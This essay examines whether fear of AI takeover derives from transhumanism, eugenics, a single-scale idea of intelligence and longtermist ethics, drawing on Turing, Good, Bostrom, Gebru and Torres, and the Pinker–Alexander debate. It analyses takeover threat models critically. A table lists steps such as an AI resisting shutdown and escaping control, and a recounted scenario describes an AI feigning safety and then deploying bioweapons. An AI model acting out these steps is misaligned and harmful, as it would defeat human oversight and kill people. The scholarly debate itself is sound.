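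Bell and Taillandier call transhumanism a "constellation" of ideas rather than one uniform ideology. They find some common features, including a habit of giving scientific or economic elites the task of choosing humanity's direction. But they also say that Bostrom broke with most earlier transhumanists when he called on states to coordinate against existential risks. He even argued that preventing human extinction overrides national sovereignty, a position very far from the Extropians' politics. In this history, AI safety grew out of transhumanism but rejected much of what earlier transhumanists believed about government.

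### Turing, Wiener and Good

The idea that machines might take control is older than any of these organisations. In his 1951 lecture "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, considered what would follow if thinking machines were possible. He thought they would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In a radio talk that year, he said that even if we could keep them subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, we would feel greatly humbled as a species.

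Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), stated the problem more exactly in 1960. In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published in *Science*, he considered a machine that acts too quickly for people to intervene once they have started it. He wrote that we had better be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire" and not an imitation of it. One of his examples was a machine that learns to plan a war by playing war games. If the rules for winning differ from what the country wants, the machine could win on points at the cost of national survival, even without any hatred of humans or wish for power.

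Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play draughts better than he did, published a refutation in *Science* a few months later. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and produces nothing that people have not put into it. Safety researchers would now say that his second point supports the concern, because people may put in the wrong thing without noticing. Two scientists were thus arguing about misaligned machines in a leading journal almost thirty years before the first issue of *Extropy*.

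The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of machine self-improvement in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, it could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was not pessimistic at the time, and his article opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

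Turing, Wiener and Good supplied most of the takeover argument before effective altruism or LessWrong existed. They argued that machines could surpass us, pursue goals that differ from what we meant, use their abilities to improve themselves further, and be difficult to switch off. Yudkowsky and Bostrom took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good, so part of the case for AI safety came from mathematics and cybernetics and only later entered transhumanist circles.

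A critic can fairly reply that these were a lecture, a few articles and a radio talk. None of the three founded an institute to prevent a takeover, and most AI researchers of the next forty years didn't pursue the question. Transhumanists turned a scattered worry into a field with staff and donors. I think the critic is right about who built the community, and the transhumanists' background probably does explain why they took superhuman machines seriously when respectable researchers didn't. That background may have led them into wishful thinking, or it may have helped them notice something early.

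### Objections to the bundle

Brennan objects that Torres confuses people's beliefs with the premises behind their conversations. Writing in Asterisk, Brennan concedes that Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen share several unusual assumptions: human minds aren't special, the future will soon become very strange, AI is among the most important technologies shaping that future, and intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who also share assumptions that would astonish a medieval peasant, such as that citizens should vote for their leaders. Nobody expects to predict someone's vote from that shared background, which we call liberal democracy. Brennan adds that an effective altruist may well accept the arguments about AI risk without accepting transhumanism.

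The comparison is a good one, but it also partly supports the critics. Brennan says that people who hold this shared worldview often cannot see it, and a group that cannot see its assumptions is badly placed to test them. The assumptions that matter here are the ones the takeover argument needs. These include the one about human minds, since there is little to fear if minds are special in a way that no machine can match, but not the one about the stars. Turing, who was not part of the transhumanist movement, also assumed that machines could think.

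Other critics attack the list itself. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing on the blog of a transhumanist-leaning think tank that Bostrom co-founded, call TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. Hughes is a transhumanist, so he has a stake, but the history supports his claim that the philosophies contradict one another. Ben Goertzel, the computer scientist who wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, published a critique in 2015 of the fears in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bell and Taillandier cite it for the complaint that Bostrom's idea of a single supreme decision-maker is a form of "AI vanguardism". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, jokes that he has never met a cosmist, yet is apparently great friends with them.

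These contradictions refute the idea that all seven ideologies amount to a single creed, but not the idea that they share a common descent, since related groups often contradict one another. In the Truthdig essay, Torres makes a fairly loose claim, comparing the bundle to suburbs that have grown into one another until no one can find the borders. But Torres also treats the ideologies as a single movement with a single plan, which the looser claim doesn't support.

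Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on machine intelligence, told Religion News Service that TESCREAL is "highly polemical" and ignores many strands in the history of AI that do not fit its story. He also blamed the lack of serious engagement with it on Gebru and Torres's habit of attacking their critics on social media. Torres replied that the concept is new and increasingly used, that polemic is in the eye of the beholder, and that there is good reason to be upset about a movement they regard as dangerous and often racist. This reply does not address the missing strands. The most important here are Turing, Wiener and Good, because they show that people can come to fear takeover by another route.

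### One ancestry, opposite conclusions

Torres has a better answer to the complaint that the bundle contains enemies. Effective accelerationism is a movement for rapid, unregulated AI development that began partly as mockery of effective altruism. Torres regards its quarrel with the people who want to halt AI as a family dispute. Religion News Service quotes Torres's view that both sides want to settle space and build a civilisation across many galaxies, but differ over timing. Brennan accepts part of this, remarking that what Lutherans hate most is a different kind of Lutheran. But Brennan doubts that Andreessen belongs in the family because, on Brennan's reading, he expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did. That reading is hard to reconcile with a passage quoted by Truthdig, in which Andreessen looks forward to AI curing all diseases and achieving interstellar travel.

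Even if Torres is right about the lineage, it cannot by itself explain why only some of those who share it fear AI. *Transhumanism and AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, places transhumanists on a spectrum of attitudes to AI, from accelerationists at one end to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who want a slowdown or a halt, at the other. The two ends disagree about the outcome they want as well as the timing. Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* notes that some accelerationists seem to welcome a future in which intelligence leaves humanity behind, perhaps only for the notoriety, while safety advocates emphatically want to prevent it. It also traces the conviction that intelligence must rid itself of humankind to Christian ways of thinking about history. If the lineage goes back that far, it includes a great many people who have never worried about AI.

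Critics can still make a more modest claim, that transhumanism may make people too ready to believe superhuman AI is coming, even if it doesn't decide whether they hope for it or fear it. The probability of a takeover is roughly the chance that someone builds such an AI multiplied by the chance that it takes over if they do. The figures below are invented to illustrate how this readiness would affect the estimate.

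| | Chance of superhuman AI | Chance of takeover if it comes | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Transhumanist who fears AI | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Transhumanist accelerationist | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |

Here a transhumanist background quadruples the first number for both transhumanists. If that increase is unjustified, it is a real bias with an identifiable source, and it makes the fearful transhumanist's estimate four times too high. But the accelerationist has the same bias and is still less worried than the outsider. The two transhumanists differ only in the second number, so whatever explains their disagreement must affect that number.

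Yudkowsky's early career comes close to a test of this, since he moved from roughly the third row to the second within a year or two. He remained a transhumanist and still expected superhuman AI, but he changed his view of what a very intelligent machine would want. Anyone who thinks ideology produced the fear therefore needs to show that it distorted that judgement. The most promising place to look is the idea of intelligence that he and Bostrom brought with them from transhumanism.

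## The eugenics claim and the idea of general intelligence

Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of AGI back past the Extropians to eugenics, the project of improving humanity by controlling who has children. Much of the resulting debate has been about whether people in AI safety are racists. A less noticed part of the thesis, that eugenicists ranked people on a single scale of intelligence, matters more for the fear of takeover, because the idea that machines will surpass us and take control may depend on that scale.

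### From Galton to the posthuman

Francis Galton, a cousin of Charles Darwin, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. He hoped that talented and healthy people would have more children and others fewer. His British followers mostly campaigned for this, but some thirty American states passed laws under which they sterilised about 60,000 people. Nazi Germany sterilised several hundred thousand.

The link between eugenics and transhumanism is Julian Huxley, who promoted the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Transhumanists acknowledge this connection, and Bostrom's own 2005 history of the movement includes both Huxley and the state eugenics programmes.

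Gebru and Torres then distinguish two waves of eugenics. First-wave eugenicists tried to change whole populations over generations by influencing or forcing people's decisions about having children. The second wave began when genetic engineering made changing a person's traits within one generation conceivable, usually at the parents' choice. They put transhumanism in the second wave and consider it the more ambitious project because transhumanists hope for a superior posthuman species, not just a better stock of humans. In their account, AGI would be both a superior being in its own right and a means for people to become posthuman.

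Finally, Gebru and Torres say that racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. Someone who feared takeover could agree, since a system built for one defined task is much easier to contain.

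The early steps are well documented, but Huxley's presidency is weaker evidence than it seems, because eugenics was respectable among British reformers of his time. John Maynard Keynes was a director of the same society, yet Keynesian economics isn't considered a branch of eugenics. A critic can fairly answer that Keynes's theory of employment had nothing to do with breeding, while Huxley's transhumanism was about improving people, so in his case the ideas carried over too. But Huxley's essay appeared three decades before the first issue of *Extropy*, and the Extropians wanted to abolish the state, which first-wave eugenicists had relied on.

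Transhumanists usually reply that eugenics was evil because it was coercive, and that parents who screen embryos for a fatal disease coerce no one. Many disability scholars are unconvinced. They point out that free choices can still express a shared judgement about whose lives are worth having, and that parents who decline to screen may come under pressure. This dispute about human enhancement is serious, but settling it would not show whether a misaligned AI would seek power. Extending the thesis from the pursuit of AGI to the fear of takeover also remains an inference.

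### Bostrom's email and the Manifest conference

Critics often cite Bostrom as evidence that eugenic attitudes persist. His 2002 paper on existential risks has a short entry on "dysgenic" pressures, meaning selection that makes a population less able. He wrote that civilisation may depend on having enough intellectually talented people, and that in some places such people seemed to have fewer children. He suggested that over a long period we might evolve into a less brainy but more fertile species. He then argued that this was not a worry, because IQ scores had been rising, parents would soon be able to select for ability, and other developments would make the issue moot long before evolution had much effect.

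Critics are right to notice that Bostrom took an old eugenicist worry seriously enough to list it. But he dismissed it because he thought technology would overtake it, so the entry is poor evidence that the worry led him to fear AI.

Bostrom's 1996 email to the Extropians list is much worse. Discussing blunt ways of speaking, he asserted that Black people are more stupid than white people, said he liked the sentence and thought it true, and used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear it. In January 2023, after learning that someone was searching the list's archive, he published the email with an apology. He called it disgusting and said it did not represent his views, in 1996 or in 2023. He also said that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care can produce differences in cognitive capacity, and left it to experts to debate whether genes contribute to differences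 between groups. Many readers thought this spoiled the apology. Oxford investigated, and Bostrom later published its conclusion that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

The email reflects badly on his character and judgement in 1996, and readers may reasonably give his unsupported opinions less weight, especially about intelligence. They can check his arguments about machines without relying on him. The Centre for Effective Altruism, his community's main coordinating body, condemned his words within days, and people on the effective altruism forum argued at length over whether his apology was good enough.

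The *Guardian* reported in June 2024 on Manifest, a prediction-market conference whose guests included people known for defending eugenics or for claims about race and intelligence. It took place at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley run by the organisation behind LessWrong. Some attendees complained on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the organisers defended their choice of guests.

Guest lists are decent evidence of what a community tolerates. That tolerance can make the group's conclusions less reliable, because people repelled by such guests will stay away, including some who would have been quick to question its ideas about intelligence. But race science and AI risk may also come up at the same events simply because rationalists pride themselves on discussing ideas that respectable people avoid, and for years AI takeover was one of those ideas. A group with that habit will collect some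 neglected truths and a lot of worthless ideas, and outsiders still have to tell them apart.

The political writer Richard Hanania, one of Manifest's guests, also fits poorly with the idea that such attitudes produce fear of AI. He has disowned racist articles he once wrote under a pseudonym, but he defends the study of IQ against its critics. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, he nevertheless sides largely with the sceptics of AI doom and doubts that extra intelligence brings ever greater power.

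### One scale for every mind

Galton also helped to create the idea that intelligence comes in amounts. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869) he sorted men into lettered grades of natural ability and used the same grades to compare whole races. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and proposed a general factor, *g*, to account for it. Intelligence tests soon gave each person tested a score, and eugenicists used low scores to justify sterilisation. Not every tester believed the score measured a definite thing. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, from Notes from the Circus, quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 admission that "Intelligence is what the tests test."

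In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Stephen Cave argues that people have long used the concept of intelligence to justify domination, by men over women and by colonisers over the colonised. He suggests five ways in which this legacy affects thinking about AI. Four concern matters such as the lack of diversity in the technology industry. The fifth is that people who equate intelligence with dominance will tend to fear a takeover by a superintelligence, because someone brought up to believe that the cleverest should rule will readily expect a cleverer machine to rule over them.

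Cave's suggestion may well explain why people so readily imagine takeover. It doesn't show that they are wrong to expect it, because whether the cleverest ought to rule is a separate question from whether they can. Colonial history is ambiguous evidence on the second question. Europeans claimed that their superior intelligence entitled them to rule, but they conquered with ships, guns, local allies and diseases. Although they didn't win through superior intelligence, their conquests show that a group with better technology can take control of people who are just as clever.

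The best-known recent case of borrowing from the IQ tradition is "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which Microsoft researchers published in March 2023. The paper claimed that GPT-4 showed early signs of AGI. It took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement in the *Wall Street Journal*, which described intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly. Gebru and Torres point out that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson wrote the statement, and 51 others signed it, amid the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book that made claims about race and IQ. The statement also gives different average IQs for different racial groups.

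Gebru and Torres are right about the source, which was a careless choice. But the researchers could have taken a similar list of abilities from almost any textbook and still given GPT-4 the same tests, which included asking it to write code that draws a unicorn. The paper also isn't an argument about takeover.

There are also definitions that owe nothing to IQ tests. In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent π as

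Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simple environments count for more. The sum puts every possible agent on one scale. However, a program's length depends on its language. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a suitable choice of language can move an agent almost anywhere on the scale, and they called the measure entirely subjective.

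Safety writers do picture intelligence as a single line. Yudkowsky drew one running from a mouse through a chimpanzee to a village idiot and Einstein, with the last two almost touching, to suggest that a machine might pass through the whole human range very quickly. Bostrom used a similar drawing in *Superintelligence*. It is less clear whether they got the idea from the IQ tradition. Hanania suggested to the cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker that years of defending IQ against bad objections had primed people to see intelligence as one real scale running across species and machines. Pinker doubted it. He could not recall superintelligence proponents discussing the science of IQ, and thought they were relying on a folk theory of IQ as "a magic potion". Pinker overlooks Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which discusses how far selecting embryos might raise IQ. Still, nearly everyone shares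 this folk theory, so it is hardly peculiar to the transhumanist lineage.

### What a takeover argument needs

Suppose that a team of human experts scores 10 at each of hacking, persuasion and laboratory biology, and an AI system scores 20, 12 and 3. The system's average is 11.7, which is higher than the humans' 10, but if biology counts double, its average falls to 9.5. We can't say which is more intelligent without first deciding how much each skill matters, and this is the objection that critics make to a single scale of intelligence. But if the system scores 20, 12 and 11, its average is higher than the humans' however we weight the skills. The same is true of Good's ultraintelligent machine, which surpasses people at *everything* intellectual. The idea of such a machine therefore makes sense without a single scale, though the machine might be very hard to build.

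Much of the takeover argument needs even less than that.

| Step in the argument | Needs a single scale? | Weaker premise that might do |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system tries to avoid being switched off | No | It can plan, and staying on helps its goal |
| It escapes control or gathers resources | No | It is better at hacking or persuasion than the people defending against it |
| It speeds up AI development | In part | It is good at AI research, and the gains spread to other skills |
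| It defeats every human response, including ones that nobody has thought of | Mostly | It is better than people at each skill that the contest turns out to require |

Critics of the single scale have their strongest case against the last row. Safety writers often compare humanity's position to playing chess against a grandmaster, where you can predict that you will lose even though you can't predict the moves. That prediction is possible in chess because there is one game, and players have ratings that predict who will win it. Applying the comparison to a struggle for control of the world requires assuming either that there is something like a chess rating for everything or that the AI is ahead in all the skills that matter. Someone who can't establish either assumption must describe a particular route to takeover and defend each step.

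The forecast *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, describes a specific route to takeover. In its darker ending, as Pinker (2026) recounts it in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a superintelligent system waits until people believe it is safe, covers the land with factories and solar panels, releases biological weapons in major cities, and uses drones to kill the survivors. The system would need to be able to deceive people, run industries, engineer pathogens and control robots, and it might acquire some of these abilities years before the others. Readers can ask how likely each one is, which they can't do if they are told only that a superintelligence would find a way.

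In the talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the software developer Maciej Cegłowski sets out the premises that Bostrom needs and attacks the step from intelligence to power. One of his examples is Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. However well Hawking could model the cat's mind, he couldn't get it into the carrier if it didn't want to go. This is a good example against the idea that intelligence alone is enough to get one's way. It is less reassuring about humans and cats in general, because people who can physically handle a cat take one to the vet every day. The risk therefore depends on which means of acting an AI system is given, and companies that sell AI agents have a strong incentive to provide them.

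Dropping the single scale helps both the sceptics and their opponents. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against treating AI capability as one linear quantity. On its account, a high score on something like an IQ test doesn't justify assuming broad ability. But a silly mistake doesn't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, because even a very capable system may fail at tasks that look obvious to us. Someone who concludes from a chatbot's arithmetic mistakes that it could never break into a bank's computers is also relying on a single scale.

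The weaker premises do lower the certainty one can reasonably have. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) criticises *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for resting on a chain from intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment, and he attributes near-certainty to both works. That fits the book, as its title suggests. It is hard to reconcile with the views of Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and whose estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity range from one in five to one in three, by Pinker's account. A person can hold an estimate of that size while admitting that several links in the chain might fail.

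### Pinker and Alexander

The idea of a single scale of intelligence received its most public attention in the autumn of 2026. Steven Pinker had been sceptical of AI doom since *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and he had also made a version of the ancestry charge, from a very different position than Gebru and Torres. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that people who fear AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective-altruist communities. He described the habit as building long chains of abstract reasoning on dubious assumptions.

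In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and probably the most widely read rationalist blogger, accused Pinker on social media of spreading personal attacks and challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He denied having called Alexander names and insisted that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. His first argument was about intelligence. As quoted in Alexander's reply, Pinker objects to treating intelligence as "a quantity of power" that one can extrapolate from animals through dull and smart humans to an omniscient machine. He holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism, good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

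Alexander answers that he doesn't need such a grand concept of intelligence. He writes that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point the series will surpass humans. He compares Pinker's objection to a 2017 spoof paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which "proved" that machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions. It is hard to say whether a short fat person is bigger than a tall thin one, but a cruise ship is bigger than both.

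He also argues that a common factor is real. Psychologists have found that cognitive abilities are correlated in rats, primates and birds, as they are in people. He cites a study of AI models by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, which found that one factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores, on tests from grammar to software engineering.

If ten tests all correlate with one another to the same degree *r*, their main common factor explains (1 + 9*r*)/10 of the variation, so the 80 per cent figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.78, which is high. But correlations like this can arise without any single underlying ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, height, vocabulary and running speed are correlated because all three increase with age. Similarly, developers use more computing power and data for some language models than for others, and more of both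 improves performance on nearly every task.

In an earlier exchange that Hanania reprints, Pinker defends *g* as a measure of differences among people but calls it completely irrelevant to AI. He compares it to an overall score in the pentathlon. Better swimmers also tend to be better fencers, but he argues that we learn nothing from this about how bodies work, and that a "superathlete" extrapolated from the scores is a fantasy.

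He is right that a common factor doesn't explain how intelligence works, but Alexander's forecast doesn't depend on such an explanation. If spending more on training improves hacking, persuasion and planning together, people should worry about all three, whatever makes them improve together. Karl Pearson, Galton's protégé and a committed eugenicist, devised the standard method for extracting such a factor. Astronomers and geneticists use the method every day, and its origin doesn't make its results less accurate.

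Alexander also has the better record on language models. Aaronson, in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, recalls that in 2022 Pinker was among those more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. GPT-3 had, for example, failed to count three trophies on a table. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 solved the trophy problem easily. Pinker has since conceded that he underestimated how capable language models would be, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, a Chinese report on his letter.

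This record supports expecting further progress, but the last step in Alexander's argument is less well supported. He admits that today's systems are "spiky", far better than people at some things and worse at others, and that progress must level off eventually. He expects the weak spots to pass human level too if improvement continues for long enough. They may, but benchmark trends are weaker evidence about skills that nobody has a good benchmark for, such as holding on to power against determined opposition. Pinker's point about experiment also still applies, because a system that designed a new pathogen would have to test whether it worked, and laboratory work is slow.

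In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, the essayist Hollis Robbins (2026) judges the dispute in Rand's voice. She asks of Alexander's smarter-than-human machine, "Smarter at what?", and gives Pinker the point for calling intelligence a mechanism. She also notes that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. IT之家 reports that Pinker rejects the paperclip story, in which an AI destroys humanity to make more paperclips, because he thinks it confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate. But he does worry about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents that lack constraints. An unconstrained agent that is good at cyberattacks already satisfies the second row of the table above, so Pinker takes this kind of danger seriously without treating intelligence as a magic potion.

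## How valuing the far future shifts weight towards extinction

Two people can agree on how likely each AI disaster is and still disagree about which to prevent first, because they differ on whose lives to count. Longtermists count everyone who might live in the future as well as everyone alive now. If they are right to do so, a disaster that ends humanity is enormously worse than one that kills billions but leaves survivors. Critics therefore have good reason to suspect that longtermist values explain some of the focus on takeover.

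### Bostrom's argument from future lives

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives go unlived because humanity has not yet settled space. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10^13 stars. He assumed that an advanced civilisation could build a computer around each star that performs 10^42 operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17. These figures give room for 10^38 simulated people, so about 10^38 lives are lost with each century of delay. For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, Bostrom also imagined ten billion biological humans around each star, in which case more than ten trillion lives are still lost with every second of delay.

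Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology quickly, even though these numbers seem to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny part of what they could support, while extinction wastes all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, which is roughly why he thought that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

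Safety researchers still use this argument against people who want to build AI quickly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) answers the complaint that humanity loses a galaxy for every year of delay by pointing out that extinction could mean losing the whole cosmos. The paper offers this as a reply to accelerationists on their own terms, but its main reason for caution is that extinction is permanent.

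In his 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", Bostrom added an estimate that doesn't assume people will settle space. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives for a century, 10^16 people will live in that period. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes Bostrom's conclusion that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. The multiplication is correct, since 10^16 × 10^−8 is 10^8, or a hundred million.

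Bostrom observes that the argument works for any view, utilitarian or not, that adds up what is good in people's lives and gives later lives as much weight as earlier ones. He thinks it could also hold with some discounting of the future, but this depends heavily on the kind of discounting. At a constant discount of 1 per cent a year, an endless future at today's level of welfare is worth only about a hundred years of the present.

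### Two AI disasters

In an example with invented probabilities, AI poses two dangers. There is a 5 per cent chance that terrorists use an AI system to design a pathogen that kills a tenth of the world's 8 billion people, after which humanity recovers. There is also a 1 per cent chance that a misaligned system takes over and kills everyone.

| Who counts | Expected loss from the pathogen | Expected loss from the takeover | Takeover compared with pathogen |
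|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now living | 40 million | 80 million | 2 to 1 |
| Also 10^16 future people | 40 million | about 100 trillion | about 2.5 million to 1 |

Someone who counts only the living has reason to work on both dangers, and might well choose the pathogen if it were a little easier to prevent. If they also counted future people, they would have hardly any reason to think about the pathogen.

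Valuing future lives can also reverse which risk ranks as worse. If the chance of the takeover is 0.1 per cent, its expected death toll among people alive today is 8 million, so the pathogen is five times worse. Adding the future lives, with the same probabilities, makes the takeover about 250,000 times worse than the pathogen.

Valuing the far future adds weight to anything that would permanently destroy it, and a takeover by machines is only one example. A pathogen that killed everyone would get the same extra weight, and so would a dictatorship that lasted forever and made life hardly worth living. Far-future values can therefore explain why people in AI safety give less weight to disasters that leave survivors who can rebuild, but not why anyone would put misaligned AI ahead of a permanent human dictatorship. The safety leaders surveyed in 2026 mostly wanted more work on the risk of such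 a dictatorship.

Bostrom counts simulated minds as people, so if the machines that replaced us had good lives, a takeover might waste very little of the future. Anyone who fears takeover because of the lost future, rather than because they don't want to be killed, therefore has to assume that the machines' future would be worth much less than ours.

The 2.5 million to 1 ratio also depends on humanity surviving for a very long time after it avoids this disaster. Thorstad argues that people have inflated the value of reducing existential risk, and his series starts with cumulative risk, the danger that builds up over many centuries. Suppose that every century carries Ord's one-in-six chance of catastrophe, and that catastrophe always means extinction. If humanity survived this century, it could expect to survive only about five more. With ten billion people in each, there would be 50 billion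 future lives instead of 10^16, and the ratio would fall from 2.5 million to 1 to about 15 to 1.

Humanity would need to last a million centuries to reach 10^16 lives at ten billion a century, so the extinction risk in each century would have to fall to around one in a million. Longtermists usually answer that our time is exceptional. *The case for reducing existential risks*, from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation in the effective-altruist movement, describes the present as the start of the most dangerous epoch in human history, in which human-caused risks are much greater than natural ones. That may be right, but the argument also relies on a forecast, not a value judgement, that later centuries will be extraordinarily safe.

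### How values enter the definition of risk

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that far-future values are built into the concept of existential risk. They wrote as insiders, Cremer at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and they consider the study of global catastrophes vital. They criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximize total well-being) and strong longtermism, which can make the far future an overwhelming moral priority. They admit that not every work drawing on this approach explicitly supports all of it, but they find much of it in the field's most widely read works.

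In 2013 Bostrom sorted existential risks by whether humanity reaches and makes good use of "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that is physically possible. Cremer and Kemp point out that, by this classification, if people lived sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress, that would be an existential catastrophe, in the same class as extinction in a nuclear war.

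Permanently deciding never to build very advanced AI could also be an existential catastrophe on this definition, if humanity needed such AI to reach maturity. So the values that make takeover look terrible also give people a reason to want the technology that makes it possible.

Ord's definition refers to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential instead of to technology. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" to decide what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't identify threats to our potential until we know what it is, and that Ord's picture of it includes a good deal of space settlement. They prefer Bostrom's definition in one respect, because readers can see the values in it and reject them.

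Cremer and Kemp propose studying four subjects separately: what would be bad about extinction, which kinds of society would be good, what causes global catastrophes, and what causes extinction. The first two are ethical and the last two are more scientific. A researcher could then estimate the chance that AI kills everyone without first deciding how many simulated people should live in the galaxy. Cremer and Kemp also want researchers to state their moral assumptions, recruit people with different values, and submit policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

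This is sensible advice, and it would leave much of the worry about takeover intact. Cremer and Kemp accept that almost everyone would want to avoid extinction, so a takeover that killed everyone would still be a concern. How bad it would be for a takeover to leave people alive but powerless depends more on what we value, though it is hard to think of a moral tradition that would welcome it. They also note that fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, but they say that being unusual doesn't make a view wrong.

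### Crary and Torres on the ethics

The philosopher Alice Crary thinks that separating the ethics from the science would not be enough, because the ethics is bad. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), she objects that once people compare every harm with the loss of trillions of lives, harms that fall short of extinction start to look minor. Her main example is climate change. She finds it chilling that anyone should be reassured by MacAskill's guess that some people would survive fifteen degrees of warming. The people who would die are disproportionately from racialised and Indigenous groups, so she sees a racist strain in longtermism, whatever its supporters intend.

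Crary also rejects the method behind the numbers. Longtermists treat well-being as something an observer could measure from no particular standpoint and add up across the ages. She argues that we can't recognise an injustice that way, because we need to know the history of the people involved and of the institutions that harmed them. If she is right, it makes no sense to ask in the abstract whether an extra happy person improves the world, and the example above should not have included the 10^16.

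*The toxic ideology of longtermism* asks why a "deviant robot takeover" should be a bigger priority than the environment. Ord thought environmental damage was more likely to lead to extinction indirectly, by causing political instability, than directly, and the paper questions why that makes it less urgent. It suggests that longtermists prefer AI because it looks like a problem they can address with the tools they have. This may well be true, and if the tools work, it is a good reason to choose a problem, but it is no reason to think the problem is likely. Ord also had a simpler reason to prioritize AI, since he put the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten and the risk from climate change at one in a thousand.

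Torres makes a similar complaint but puts more emphasis on what longtermist values might excuse. Asterisk quotes Torres as saying that longtermists see the eight billion deaths in an "AGI apocalypse" as mattering much less than "the nonbirth of trillions and trillions of future people". After Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, Torres warned in Salon (2022) that longtermism could "justify" actions much worse than the fraud Bankman-Fried appeared to have committed. Torres distinguishes a radical longtermism from the moderate version in MacAskill's popular book. The warning applies most strongly to the radical version, because very few present harms could outweigh 10^16 future lives.

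In an April talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) applied her criticism to AI safety itself. She argues that longtermism lets AI companies present the race to AGI as philanthropy and treat the harms they cause now as acceptable. Bostrom's argument implies that humanity should eventually develop advanced technology, but it doesn't justify racing, since it also implies that removing one percentage point of risk would be worth a ten-million-year delay.

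Crary also doubts in the talk that language models will become agents, because agency involves stepping back from an impulse and asking whether one should act on it. This is a claim about machines, and its truth doesn't depend on any view about future people. The takeover argument doesn't require agency in this sense, however. A system that plans ahead and avoids being switched off could be dangerous without ever asking whether it should act as it does.

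### Counting only the living

The ethicists' objections would do less damage to AI safety if people could argue for it without counting future people. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive. Someone can think that is worth a great deal of money without accepting longtermism.

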